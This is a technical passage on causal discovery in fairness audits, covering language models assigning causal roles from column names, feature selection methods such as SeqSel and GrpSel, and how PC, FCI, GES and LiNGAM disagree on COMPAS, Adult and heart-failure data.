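Unlike PC's output, a language model's output depends on what the columns are called. According to *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026), models choose causal directions more accurately with real variable names than with anonymous names or shuffled descriptions. Removing the benchmark's name reduces accuracy much less than shuffling the descriptions does. This suggests that the models use what the names mean, though it doesn't rule out familiarity with the benchmarks.

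Relying on column names makes the approach possible but creates a risk in an audit. In the Adult dataset, the column "relationship" means position in the household, and a model that sees only the name could easily misread it. An employer who writes the column descriptions could also influence the audit's result.

Kumar and colleagues found that when one column influenced another only through a third, the models called it a direct cause 40.0% of the time. They made the same claim 36.0% of the time when the true arrow ran the other way, and 28.2% of the time for other pairs without an arrow. In an audit, the first mistake can make an indirect effect look like direct discrimination, and the second can make a mediator look like a confounder. The models gave a confidence of at least 80 out of 100 in more than four-fifths of each of these two kinds of mistake.

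Some of these answers may be defensible, because each benchmark has only one reference graph and experts often disagree. The Alzheimer's graph includes every arrow that at least two of its five experts drew. If only two experts drew an arrow, a model that leaves it out is marked wrong even though it agrees with the other three.

Agreement between answers is a somewhat better guide than stated confidence. Kumar and colleagues asked the larger models each question in five ways and kept only the arrows that at least four of the answers supported. Precision rose from 0.250 to 0.331, so about two-thirds of the remaining arrows were still wrong according to the reference graph.

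### Tests of current models

The models in these experiments are far weaker than the best ones available in late 2026. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested 12 newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on invented stories with matching data. The tasks included listing the variables that an analyst must not hold fixed and recognising when the data cannot identify an effect. Every model recovered the causal graph implied by the story almost perfectly. In the realistic exam, GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the tasks that had a right or wrong answer, and Gemma 4 26B passed 59.2%. The most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect was identifiable when it was not.

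These results show that the best current models can identify variables' roles very well from a causal story, but the story includes the causal directions, which a personnel table lacks.

*SurroPilot* (2026) comes closer to assigning roles from column names, using data from a clinical trial. GPT-5.4 chose the same mediator as the human experts, an immune cell count at 20 weeks, and found 88% of the covariates they selected. The test covers only one data set with one mediator, and the phrase "at 20 weeks" makes it clear that the measurement came after treatment began, which columns in fairness data rarely do.

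### Combining models with data

One reply to these objections is to combine the language model with a data-driven algorithm. Srivastava and colleagues give the PC algorithm the arrows from the language model's breadth-first search and prevent it from deleting them. The table shows F1 scores on three graphs from recent research, with simulated data for the first two.

| Graph | PC alone | Language model alone | Combined |
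|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 and breathing | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Swedish bus delays | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

Combining the language model with data gives the best results each time, but here the model's graph takes precedence when they conflict. *CausalSteward* (Tagliapietra, Marchioni and colleagues, 2026) also uses the model's graph as a constraint, and a data-driven algorithm then adds arrows. The system can also question a human expert, and it performed well only with both the expert and a document search.

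Srivastava and colleagues also tried using the data to delete arrows from the combined graph, and the F1 scores fell. This is weak evidence against using data this way because, by their description, they deleted the arrows with the smallest p-values first, and a small p-value in an independence test is evidence that an arrow belongs in the graph. On the COVID-19 graph, deleting half the arrows reduced precision from 0.64 to 0.42, whereas deleting half at random should have left it about the same.

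Nagesh and colleagues tried a version that uses the data to score graphs and resolve loops. It raised the F1 score on Child from 0.222 to 0.326, but lowered it on Asia from 0.750 to 0.571 and on the Alzheimer's graph from 0.757 to 0.562. With only 100 records, the data may have been too noisy to help.

A stricter combination would use PC to find the lines and colliders, and use the language model only to direct the lines that PC leaves undirected. In the hiring table, PC has ruled out a collider at belief, so the data could rule out an answer that made both status and community service causes of belief. But the data could not rule out an answer that belief influences status, which would turn the confounder into a mediator.

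## Which features are irrelevant, and what removing them does

Berarducci and colleagues also want structure-learning algorithms to remove irrelevant features for FairMind. A column can be irrelevant because it has no connection to X or Y, because a particular estimate doesn't need it, or because it is useless for predicting Y, and a column that is irrelevant in one of these ways may be essential in another. Designers of fair predictors also remove columns because they pass on the influence of the protected attribute, although those columns are often among the most relevant in the table.

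### Irrelevant to what?

The last digit of the application number has no open path to belief or selection, so both algorithms from Maasch and colleagues, LDP and LD3, remove it at the start.

Even an unconnected column can be useful for prediction. Suppose only some of the employer's sites issue staff passes, and the site has nothing to do with applicants' politics or their chances of being hired. The path site → pass ← selection is closed, so the site is unconnected to belief and selection. But anyone using the records to work out who got a job needs to know the site. A person without a pass was rejected if the site issues passes, but may have been hired if it doesn't.

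The columns relevant to predicting Y are those in its Markov blanket, which consists of Y's parents, its direct effects and the other parents of those effects. Once these are known, no other column adds any information about Y. In the hiring example, the blanket of selection contains status, community service and vacancies (parents), union activism and the staff pass (direct effects), and the site (another parent of the pass). It also contains belief, even if the employer ignores politics, because belief is another parent of union activism. An auditor who mistook the blanket for a list of the employer's criteria would therefore report direct discrimination based on belief. Maasch and colleagues note that many algorithms for learning Markov blankets cannot distinguish among these three kinds of variable. If Y has no effects in the table, the blanket is just Y's parents.

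Rutsch, Magliacane and van der Pas (2025) give the most exact definition of an irrelevant column for estimating an effect, in *Finite sample-optimal adjustment sets in linear Gaussian causal models*. They assume that Y is the only effect of X in the table, so there are no mediators. They delete the arrow from X to Y and call a column irrelevant if it is then d-separated from Y whichever other columns the analyst holds fixed. Unconnected columns meet this definition, and so do instruments such as the canvasser's visit.

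The words "whichever other columns" make the definition strict. In the debating-club example, parents' politics is not irrelevant, even though it looks like an instrument because it influences selection only through the applicant's own belief. Holding club membership fixed opens a path from parents' politics through the club and natural confidence to selection. Holding parents' politics fixed as well stops that path from distorting the effect of belief.

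When a dataset contains mediators, a column can be necessary for estimating one effect and harmful for estimating another. The table shows what to do with each column in the original hiring example.

| Column | Total effect of belief | Direct effect of belief | Predicting selection | Does LDP use it to label other columns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socio-economic status | hold fixed | hold fixed | useful | yes |
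| Community service | leave out | hold fixed | useful | no |
| Vacancies | hold fixed for precision | hold fixed for precision | useful | yes |
| Canvasser's visit | leave out | leave out | useless | yes |
| Union activism | leave out | leave out | useful | no |
| Staff pass | leave out | leave out | useful | no |
| Party newsletter | leave out | leave out | useless | no |
| Last digit | leave out | leave out | useless | no |

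LDP needs the canvasser's visit to separate confounders from mediators, even though the visit is useless for estimating either effect and for prediction. The staff pass predicts selection very well, but an analyst must not hold it fixed when estimating either effect.

A column that is unsafe for a fair predictor may still be relevant to an audit. If belief influences where people live and the employer prefers certain neighbourhoods, a predictor that uses address will pass on the influence of belief. Its designer may have to leave address out, but an auditor needs it to separate the indirect effect of belief from the direct one. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that most features are often descendants of the protected attribute, which a counterfactually fair predictor may have to leave out. An auditor who removed all of these as irrelevant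 would have very little left to analyse.

### Why a shorter list gives a better estimate

Suppose all relations are linear, all errors are normal and an analyst with n records holds k columns fixed. Rutsch and colleagues show that the variance of the estimated effect is

(variation left in Y) / (variation left in X) × 1 / (n − k − 3).

The variation left in X is what the k columns do not explain. The variation left in Y is what X and the k columns together do not explain.

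An unconnected column explains nothing, so holding it fixed only increases k. With 103 records, holding forty such columns fixed multiplies the variance by 100/60, an increase of about 67%. With 1,003 records, holding the same forty fixed increases the variance by only about 4%.

Holding an instrument fixed does more damage because the instrument explains part of X. If it explains three-quarters of the variation in X, the variance of the estimate roughly quadruples. Holding it fixed also amplifies any existing bias. Suppose the table has no column for status. People's politics differ partly because of the canvasser's visit, which is harmless, and partly because of status, which distorts the estimate. Holding the visit fixed removes only the harmless differences, so status accounts for a larger share of those that remain. In a linear model, holding fixed an instrument that explains three-quarters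 of the variation in X also quadruples this bias.

Rutsch and colleagues prove that holding an irrelevant column fixed always increases the mean squared error (the variance plus the square of the bias), no matter which other columns the analyst holds fixed.

Causes of Y that are unrelated to X, such as vacancies, instead reduce the variance by explaining part of Y, and they don't change the bias. Adding a group of them lowers the error if they explain a share of Y's remaining variation greater than their number divided by n − k − 3. If nothing else is held fixed, a single column must explain more than 0.1% with 1,003 records, and ten columns must together explain more than a sixth with 63 records. An analyst should therefore keep such columns unless the sample is small and they explain little.

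The same reasoning can even favour leaving out a confounder. In one of Rutsch and colleagues' simulated models with ten records, the adjustment set that works best in very large samples had a mean squared error of 0.123. Adjusting for just one column left some confounding but reduced the error to 0.0003. However, their method for finding the best set from the data only reduced it to 0.093, because the method has to estimate the bias. Auditors have particular reason to be reluctant to accept bias in exchange for a lower error. Sampling errors tend to average out over repeated audits, but the bias from a missing confounder would tend to push every audit's result in the same direction.

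Maasch and colleagues measured how keeping every column affects the variance of the direct effect estimate in two simulated models, one linear and one nonlinear. Each had 15 columns besides X and Y, but estimating the direct effect required only three: a confounder, a mediator and a cause of Y unrelated to X. In the linear model, the variance was 7.8 to 9.6 times higher with all 15 columns than with the necessary three. In the nonlinear model, it was at least 12.6 times higher.

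The number of columns explains little of this increase. By the formula above, going from three columns to 15 with 100 records raises the variance by only about 15%. Most of the increase must come from columns closely related to X, such as instruments and side effects of X. In the linear result, the variance also did not fall as the sample grew from 100 to 10,000 records. Sampling error would have fallen, so some of the variation must have another source.

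In the nonlinear model with 1,000 records, the average estimate was about −0.01 using all 15 columns and 0.35 using the three that LD3 usually identified, even though keeping all the columns should not, in theory, bias the estimate. An auditor who kept every column to be safe could have concluded that there was no direct effect.

A shorter list is also easier for a person to check. On two benchmark networks, LD3 reduced the number of columns to hold fixed by at least 95.4%. It kept two of 44 candidate columns in the first network and four or five of 221 in the second. In the second, it missed about 9% of the parents of Y even with 50,000 records.

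### What goes wrong when a needed column is missing

In the first version of the military-service example, the whole gap of −0.16 is indirect if service is labeled a mediator and spurious if it is labeled a confounder. If the analyst removes the service column, there is no variable left to hold fixed, and the formula for the direct effect reduces to the raw gap. The audit then reports a direct effect of −0.16, even though the employer never considers politics.

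In the second version, the employer does penalise liberals who served. Removing the column then inflates the direct effect from −0.08 or −0.06 (depending on the label) to −0.20.

Few people would deliberately remove an important feature, but automatic methods usually rely on statistical tests, which can miss a relation. Suppose a table has 960 conservatives and 40 liberals, and the employer values military service only in liberals, perhaps as reassurance about their patriotism. Sixteen of the liberals served, and the employer hires 50% of liberals who served and 20% of those who didn't. A test among the liberals at the usual 5% level would miss this 30-point difference about half the time. A test on the whole table would miss it more often, because service makes no difference for the 960 conservatives. An analyst who then removed service would lose the evidence that the employer judges liberals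 by a criterion it doesn't apply to conservatives.

*Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) proposes choosing features by their conditional mutual information, which measures how much group membership still reveals about the outcome once the features are known. It is zero exactly when group membership and the outcome are independent given the features. The paper cautions that a test that rarely rejects independence does not establish it. A better rule is to remove a feature only if the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. In the example above, the margin of error among liberals is about plus or minus 29 points, so this rule could hardly ever justify removing service.

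More data would not help if two columns matter only in combination. Suppose an employer has day jobs and night jobs, and hires exactly those applicants whose preferred shift matches the vacancy. Half the applicants prefer nights, and half the vacancies are for nights, whatever the applicant prefers. Half of the applicants who prefer nights are then hired, and so are half of those who prefer days. Each column by itself is unrelated to selection, but together they determine it. LDP and LD3 would remove both as unconnected if neither is related to belief.

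Analysts sometimes check whether features are relevant by removing their columns to see if the estimate changes. This fails when the biases from confounders cancel. Suppose status makes liberals look 8 points worse than their politics alone would, and age makes them look 8 points better. Removing both columns leaves the estimate unchanged, though removing only one would change it by 8 points.

In *ConfoundingSHAP*, Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026) propose a way to detect such columns. They hold some columns fixed and compare the observed difference between groups with the causal effect obtained from all the columns. They then calculate how much each column contributes to removing the discrepancy, averaged over all possible sets of other columns. This average, called a Shapley value, comes from a method in game theory for dividing the gains from cooperation. Status would get −8 and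 age +8, which correctly sum to a total bias of zero.

A Shapley value of zero does not prove that a column is irrelevant, because the column's contributions can cancel. The method also assumes that every column precedes X, so if the table contained a mediator, the method would count the indirect effect as confounding.

### Removing features before or after assigning roles

Selecting features before building the model, as machine-learning projects often do, is a bad order for an audit that has to learn the features' roles from data. The draft lottery influences selection only through military service, and the canvasser's visit influences it only through politics. Neither is in the Markov blanket of selection, so a program that kept only the blanket would delete both. Without them, the analyst can no longer test whether service is a mediator or a confounder.

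The same kind of feature selection can remove variables that LDP needs for adjustment. In the earlier example of family wealth and school grades, wealth is outside the blanket because it adds no information about selection once grades are known. An analyst who knows that grades are a confounder can safely remove wealth and hold grades fixed. But LDP mislabels grades as post-treatment, so it cannot find a valid adjustment set if a program has already removed wealth.

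It is therefore safer to assign roles first and then make a separate list of features for each effect. Estimating the total effect requires a set of confounders that closes every backdoor path, and including causes of Y such as vacancies helps. Estimating the direct effect requires the parents of Y. Community service can then be on the list for the direct effect but not on the list for the total effect.

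Analysts can remove some columns at the start. If dates show that the employer issued the staff pass after the decision, they can exclude it without an algorithm, and LD3 requires its removal. Removing unconnected columns early is also reasonable in a large sample, although it risks losing columns that matter only jointly. Keeping the other columns for longer adds work, because learning a graph with forty columns takes many more tests than learning one with ten.

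### Selecting features for a fair predictor

*Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness* (Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) addresses a different task, in which a company wants to add columns to its training data to improve a predictor without making it less fair. Fairness here means interventional fairness, so the analyst must choose the admissible columns, through which X is allowed to influence predictions, but does not need a causal graph.

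Their first algorithm, SeqSel, works in two steps:

1. Keep a column if it is unrelated to X with some set of admissible columns held fixed. The set can be empty.
2. Of the remaining columns, keep any that is unrelated to Y with all the admissible columns and all the columns from step 1 held fixed.

Suppose X is political belief, nothing in the table influences belief, and community service is the only admissible column. Step 1 keeps vacancies, which are unrelated to belief, and the charity's thank-you letter, which is unrelated to belief among people who do the same amount of service. Address is related to belief and influences selection, so it fails both steps. The party newsletter fails too, because it gives information about belief and therefore about address. If the employer ignored both politics and address, step 2 would keep the newsletter.

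Galhotra and colleagues prove that a predictor using the admissible columns and the columns SeqSel keeps is fair. The proof assumes that faithfulness holds, the test results are correct, Y does not affect any other column in the table, and the predictor makes the best possible use of its columns. They also show that a unique largest set of fair columns exists, but independence tests cannot always find all of it.

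The assumption about the best possible predictor matters for step 2, which keeps columns because they are useless for prediction. The best possible predictor would ignore the newsletter, but a real one trained on a limited sample might use it. Galhotra and colleagues found that several of the columns from step 2 contributed to their classifiers' predictions. Skipping this step seems safer, because leaving out useless columns does not make predictions worse, and the guarantee does not apply if the classifier uses them.

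SeqSel also removes confounders. If socio-economic status influences both political belief and selection, it fails both steps, just as address does. But changing people's political beliefs would not change their earlier socio-economic status, so a predictor could use status and still meet the definition of fairness. The proofs exclude this case by assuming that X, here political belief, has no causes. For a predictor, the only harm in dropping status is lower accuracy. But an auditor could not use the list of dropped columns as a list of mediators, because it would also contain confounders.

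Columns that matter only jointly cause the opposite error. Suppose a personnel system stores each applicant's political beliefs in scrambled form in one column and the random key in another. Neither column is related to those beliefs by itself, so SeqSel keeps both, and a classifier could combine them to recover the beliefs. SeqSel relies on the composition axiom, which says that if X is unrelated to each of two columns, it is unrelated to the pair. Faithfulness implies this axiom, and the example violates both.

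The second algorithm, GrpSel, uses fewer tests by checking many columns together. If a whole group passes, GrpSel keeps all of it. Otherwise it splits the group in half at random and tests each half. Its group test would detect that the key and the scrambled column together reveal belief, but GrpSel would then separate the two columns, test each alone and keep both.

Galhotra and colleagues tested the algorithms on four sources of real data. The table gives the conditional mutual information between the protected attribute and the actual outcomes, given the admissible columns, followed by the same measure for the predictions of a classifier that used the columns GrpSel selected.

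| Data | Protected attribute | Admissible columns | Actual outcomes | Predictions | Tests, SeqSel | Tests, GrpSel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending, version 1 | race | arthritis | 0.015 | 0.0 | 343 | 247 |
| Medical spending, version 2 | race | arthritis, mental health | 0.014 | 0.0 | 420 | 390 |
| German credit | age | account status | 0.018 | 0.002 | 525 | 81 |
| COMPAS | race | prior convictions, age, charge severity | 0.01 | 0.0 | 257 | 83 |
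| Adult | sex | hours, occupation, age, education | 0.03 | 0.01 | 125 | 23 |

Classifiers that used every column were the most accurate and the least fair, while those that used only the admissible columns were fair but much less accurate. Classifiers that used the features selected by SeqSel or GrpSel were about as fair as the admissible-only ones, without losing much accuracy. They were also fairer and more accurate than classifiers whose features were chosen from a graph learned by PC.

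These results depend heavily on what the analyst declared admissible. In the Adult data, the analyst allowed sex to influence predictions through working hours, occupation and education without counting this as unfair, and a third of the original dependence on sex remained.

Running many tests also causes mistakes. In simulated tables with 1,000 records, SeqSel wrongly dropped about 5 safe columns when there were 500 candidates and about 47 when there were 1,000. GrpSel made no such mistakes with up to 900 candidates and fewer than 5 with 1,000. But GrpSel can wrongly keep columns. If a test on several hundred columns fails to detect that one of them reveals race, GrpSel keeps them all. Such a miss is more likely when minority groups are small.

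Later methods make more use of Markov blankets. *Fair Causal Feature Selection* (2023) introduces FairCFS, which learns the blankets of the outcome and the protected attribute to find features independent of the protected attribute. On seven real data sets, it achieved comparable accuracy and better fairness. The paper warns that its independence tests may be unreliable in small samples.

*Fair Streaming Feature Selection* (2024) handles features that arrive one at a time. It treats a feature as fair if the feature is independent of the protected attribute given that attribute's Markov blanket. But every feature outside the blanket meets this condition by definition, including distant effects of the protected attribute. In the hiring example, the charity's letter would count as fair because community service is in belief's Markov blanket. A predictor that used the letter without holding service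 fixed would still be influenced by belief.

Evidence conflicts on whether a fair selection of features stays fair when the data change. In simulated test data, Galhotra and colleagues changed how strongly the protected attribute influenced the outcome through particular features. Predictors built with SeqSel and GrpSel kept equal error rates across groups, while the error rates of earlier methods that modify the training data differed by up to 15%. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) tested four feature-selection methods under a change in how common each outcome is and found that none was robust. The effect of feature selection on fairness also varied with the causal relations between the features. An employer who selects features in a year of rapid hiring should therefore check them again when hiring slows.

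## How far the learned roles agree on real data

Structure-learning algorithms don't reliably recover the true roles, so an auditor's choice of algorithm can matter. Because nobody knows the true causal graph behind a real table of defendants or employees, researchers usually settle for checking whether several algorithms lead to the same conclusion about fairness on the same records.

### Race and reoffending

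Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, used five columns of the COMPAS records: race, sex, age, prior offences, and whether the person committed another violent crime within two years. They ran PC, FCI, GES and SBCN (Suppes-Bayes causal network). SBCN links particular values, such as "under 25", instead of whole columns. The only background knowledge they supplied was that race, sex and age come first, then prior offences, then reoffending.

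When an algorithm left a line undirected, they tried every direction that didn't create a new collider and recalculated the effects each time. They counted influence through age or sex as unfair and influence through prior offences as justified.

With no confounders, the total effect of race equals the raw gap of 12.5 points between non-white and white defendants. With age and sex as confounders, it falls to 5 points, and the unfair indirect effect changes sign. In the table, a negative number means the effect favours non-white defendants.

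| Role of age | Role of sex | Algorithm | Unfair indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| mediator | mediator | PC | 9.6 points |
| mediator | confounder | PC | −1.8 points |
| confounder | mediator | PC | −6.4 points |
| confounder | confounder | FCI | 0 |

In the first three rows, race influences a person's age or sex, which is impossible. Only the last row is credible, but PC cannot produce it, because arrows from both age and sex into race would create a collider that its tests had ruled out. Ruling out race's influence on age and sex from the start would have removed most of this disagreement and left the smallest total effect, 5 points.

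The effect of −6.4 points is also suspiciously large for a path that runs only through sex. Such an effect is roughly the difference in the share of men between the groups, multiplied by the effect of being a man on reoffending. If the shares differed by 10 points, men's reoffending rate would have to be 64 points higher than women's. Binkytė and colleagues call the change of sign a form of Simpson's paradox, but their estimation method may be partly responsible.

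The algorithms also disagree about direct discrimination. PC and FCI find an arrow from race to reoffending, while GES and SBCN don't.

### Sex and income

Binkytė and colleagues used 32,561 records from the Adult data, with seven columns: sex, age, education, marital status, type of employer, weekly hours and income. They counted influence through age or marital status as unfair and influence through education as justified.

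With the graph from PC and FCI, the unfair indirect effect against women is 18.4 points if sex influences age and −0.3 points if it doesn't. Here too, common sense rules out sex influencing age. But this time the algorithms still disagree when age is a confounder, because the graph from GES gives an unfair effect of 11.9 points.

The results differ because PC and FCI include paths from sex through education, which carry a justified effect of 13.2 points, while the only remaining indirect path in the GES graph runs through marital status. The unfair and justified parts add up to about 13 points with PC and FCI and about 12 with GES, so the graphs differ mainly in how they divide a similar total. An auditor using PC would attribute nearly all of that total to education, while one using GES would blame marital status.

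Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ran PC, GES and FCI on the Adult data with a longer list of columns. They classified the paths from race, sex, age and marital status to income as visible, absent or unresolved. PC's graph has a direct arrow from sex to income, as well as paths through marital status, household relationship, type of employer and hours. GES's graph also has the direct arrow from sex, but no directed path from race to income. In FCI's graph, only marital status has a fully directed path to income, and race, sex and age are unresolved. No path is fully directed in all three graphs.

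The two studies used the same data and the same three algorithms, but they give different answers about whether sex directly influences income.

| Study | PC | GES | FCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binkytė and colleagues | no direct arrow | no direct arrow | no direct arrow |
| Zanna and colleagues | direct arrow | direct arrow | unresolved |

The shorter list of columns is an unlikely explanation, because it leaves out occupation, and leaving out a likely mediator should make a direct arrow more likely, not less. The choice of tests, the coding of the columns and the rules about time order are more plausible, and an auditor can change all three while still reporting the same algorithm.

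The size of the estimated effect varies just as much. Zanna and Sano calculated a total effect on income in the Adult data of 0.3861 with PC's graph, 0.2142 with GES's graph and 0.0077 with the graph from their own language-model system, a fiftyfold range.

### Sex and death from heart failure

An advantage of medical data is that an expert can draw a graph for comparison. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026) uses such a graph as a benchmark for the records of 299 heart-failure patients, with gender as the protected attribute and death as the outcome. The benchmark graph connects 27 of the 78 possible pairs among the table's 13 columns.

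The algorithms were PC, FCI, GES and ICA-LiNGAM, a version of LiNGAM. Recall is the share of the benchmark's 27 lines that an algorithm found. The last column gives the average number of matches from placing the same number of lines at random.

| Algorithm | Lines found | Also in the benchmark | Recall | Matches expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 11 | 7 | 0.26 | 3.8 |
| FCI | 11 | 7 | 0.26 | 3.8 |
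| GES | 7 | 6 | 0.22 | 2.4 |
| ICA-LiNGAM | 13 | 10 | 0.37 | 4.5 |

Such a comparison with chance is called a negative control, and Anne Helby Petersen argued for it in 2024. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) applies it by drawing random graphs with as many arrows as the learned one and counting how often they come at least as close to the truth. All four algorithms did better than chance on the heart data. Only about 4% of random sets of 11 lines would match the benchmark as often as PC and FCI did. But they missed most of the benchmark's lines. The scores also ignore direction, so they don't show whether an algorithm can tell a mediator from a confounder.

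Nagesh and colleagues then compared the effects of gender under two of the graphs, the benchmark and FCI's. The direct effect was −6.88% with the benchmark and +3.17% with FCI's graph, and the indirect effect was −4.48% and +5.03%, respectively.

These changes of sign are weak evidence of a real difference. With the benchmark graph, the standard deviations of both effects exceeded 39%, so either effect could easily have been zero or had the opposite sign. With FCI's graph, the standard deviations were below 10%, but that does not make the graph more trustworthy. It has a single mediator, which leaves less to estimate, so an algorithm that misses real mediators can make an audit look more precise.

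The roles changed more clearly than the effects. Ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, was the only column that was a mediator in both graphs, and its contribution fell from 3.59% to 2.41%. Every other column moved from the indirect effect to the spurious one. That would make smoking and diabetes confounders of gender and death, although neither can influence a patient's sex. This could be right only if something else linked them to sex, such as which patients reach the hospital.

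Nagesh and colleagues built the benchmark from the medical literature and one expert's advice, and they acknowledge that it contains loops, which none of the four algorithms allows. It also treats poor follow-up as a cause of death. But the follow-up column records how long staff monitored each patient, and death ends the monitoring, so the column is at least partly an effect of death. A recall of 0.37 therefore measures agreement with one reasonable but flawed account.

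### Why the graphs differ

Small samples are the only one of the four main causes of disagreement that more records would reliably fix. With 299 patients, a test at the usual 5% level misses a partial correlation of 0.11 about half the time. With 30,000 patients, it would miss a partial correlation of 0.011 about as often. Small samples probably explain much of the low recall in the heart-failure study, but not the disagreement about the Adult data, which have more than 30,000 records.

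*How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) calls for researchers to report both small-sample errors and wrong assumptions. If the table lacks a common cause of two columns, PC will connect them with a line that shouldn't be there, and a larger sample will make this mistake more likely. FCI allows for the missing cause, so the two algorithms can disagree however many records they have.

Assumptions about the shape of the data can also cause disagreement. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* describes software that learns graphs from the Adult data, fits a statistical model to each, generates new records and trains classifiers on them. One measure was the gap between men and women in how often a classifier correctly identifies high earners. Leaving out gender reduced this gap by 0.13 under one graph and increased it by 0.09 under another that the paper treats as equivalent.

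If two graphs are equivalent, sufficiently flexible models based on them should generate the same kind of records, so leaving out gender should have the same effect in both. The fitted models were not that flexible, for example because they assumed that weekly hours follow a bell curve around a linear prediction. On average, only 40% to 53% of the generated records were close enough to the real ones to pass the software's check. The software also searches for pairs of graphs that disagree, so the example is worse than a typical case.

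The third cause is coarse measurement. Suppose an employer pays everyone £20 an hour, and full-time men work 45 hours a week on average while full-time women work 40. If the table records only "full time" or "part time", full-time men will earn £100 a week more than full-time women, and the difference will look like a direct effect of sex. Adding a column with the actual hours would fix this, whereas adding more records would only make the false arrow more statistically significant.

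Coarse columns also rule out some methods. Binkytė and colleagues did not use LiNGAM on the COMPAS or Adult data because it needs numerical columns. Nagesh and colleagues ran it on a table with several yes-or-no columns, and it had the best recall. They did not score directions, though, so this doesn't show that its arrows pointed the right way.

Tests cannot choose among the graphs in an equivalence class. Binkytė and colleagues showed this with 100,000 artificial records generated from a known graph with six columns, seven arrows and normally distributed errors. PC, FCI and GES all found the seven connections and directed four of them correctly. The other three would stay undirected with any number of records. Knowing that the first column precedes the second in time would be enough to direct two of them. LiNGAM recovered the whole graph when the errors were uniformly distributed, but got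 it wrong when they were normally distributed.

The number of graphs left over depends on the algorithm as well as the data. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, PC leaves 32 graphs for the Adult data and GES leaves 4. For a set of student records, GES leaves 4 and PC leaves 1, though even a single remaining graph can be wrong.

### Averaging over plausible graphs

An auditor who can't determine the roles can still report how much the conclusion depends on them. Valério and colleagues resample the records, learn a class of graphs from each sample, and report the average share of decisions that would switch, with an interval around it. Resampling accounts for the uncertainty from small samples, and listing every graph in each class accounts for the graphs that data can't distinguish. The method assumes that there are no hidden common causes, so the interval doesn't cover the error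 they would introduce.

In the simulation with three columns, requiring the protected attribute to come first raised the average switch rate from 20.5% to 57.9% and cut the number of graphs from 327 to 109. The lower rate is about a third of the higher one because the attribute comes first in about a third of the 327 graphs, and in most of the others it influences nothing. The 20.5% therefore mainly reflects how many graphs of each kind the method listed, and nothing in the data makes those graphs equally probable.

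Each resample also contributes every graph in its class. A resample whose class has 32 graphs therefore counts 32 times as much as one whose class has a single graph, although it contains less information about direction. Giving each resample the same total weight would avoid this.

The narrow intervals for real data have a simple explanation too. The rules for the COMPAS and Adult data leave the protected attribute with no causes. If there are also no hidden common causes, the attribute's total effect on any column is just the observed association between them, whichever way the arrows among the later columns run. The switch rate then hardly depends on which graph is right. This is how the interval for the Adult data could shrink even though disagreement among the graphs rose from 0.50 to 0.67 on the scale from 0 to 1. (The Adult analysis used only 10 resamples, and the paper reports 29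 different classes from them, which must be a mistake because each resample gives one class.)

For COMPAS, the choice of classifier mattered more than the choice of graph. If white defendants were Black, 26.5% of favourable predictions would switch with a logistic regression (interval across graphs 24.5% to 29.1%) and 42.2% with a random forest (41.7% to 42.3%). These results are good reason to suspect that the classifiers are unfair, but they depend on the rule about race, and the intervals don't show how much they depend on it.

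### Reporting a range

An auditor can report the range of effects across the possible graphs instead of weighting the graphs. For the earlier predictor that uses only socio-economic status and community service, becoming liberal changes the prediction by 16, 8, 24 or 24 points under the four possible graphs of the hiring table. The range is 8 to 24 points, so the auditor can conclude that political belief influences the prediction without knowing which column is the mediator. If the range included zero, the auditor could not draw that conclusion.

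In *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, Su, Tan and colleagues calculate lower and upper bounds by going through the possible sets of descendants of the protected attribute, without listing every graph. They find these sets with a limited number of tests around that attribute and treat the gap between the bounds as unavoidable causal uncertainty.

Their formula can make the range wider than necessary because it includes every subset of the possible descendants. In the hiring table, one subset contains neither status nor community service and gives an effect of zero, even though belief influences at least one of them in all four graphs. The range would then be 0 to 24 points, and the auditor could no longer conclude that belief matters. The range can also exclude the true effect because, as Su and colleagues note, a single reversed arrow in the learned graph can put columns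 in the wrong group.

Hidden common causes add a further difficulty, since the data may not determine an effect even when the auditor knows the graph. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, propose a procedure for this case, which works for categorical data:

1. Use FCI to learn a class of graphs that allows for hidden common causes.
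2. Discard the graphs that contradict what experts know.
3. For each remaining graph, sample many versions of the hidden variables and mechanisms that fit the data, and calculate the effect under each version.
4. Pool the results from all the graphs, and report their average and an interval.

In the COMPAS data, the estimated spurious effect of being African-American on the risk score is positive, and the estimated direct effect of being older is negative. Unlike a single estimate, the interval can show that the data are compatible with effects of different sizes or signs.

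Step 4 partly brings back the weighting problem. If 50 graphs remain and each contributes the same number of samples, a single graph with very different estimates contributes only 2% of them. A 95% interval drops the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of samples, so it could exclude that graph completely. An auditor who wants to cover every graph should report the full range, which the procedure also allows.

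### Withholding a verdict

Sometimes the range is too wide for the data to settle the question. Zanna and colleagues argue that "unresolved" should be an acceptable result of an audit. They propose that auditors attach a Causal Card, a short document that records the claim, the graphs considered, the main assumptions and omissions, how stable the finding is, its status (stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved) and the action that follows.

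The status applies to a particular claim, not to the whole graph. In the earlier example of the employer who penalises liberal veterans, the direct effect is negative whether military service is a confounder or a mediator. The claim that the employer treats liberal veterans worse than conservative veterans is therefore stable. The claim that politics also harms liberals' chances through military service is unresolved, because that part of the gap is spurious if service is a confounder. A useful card would list the dates of enlistment and political conversion as evidence that could help settle the second claim.

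In their card for the Adult data, Zanna and colleagues describe the evidence as assumption-sensitive or unresolved, and advise against using any one of the three graphs to claim that a discriminatory path does or doesn't exist. They also distinguish "the algorithm found no path from race to income", a result that depends on the columns and the method, from "race does not influence income", which is a claim about the world.

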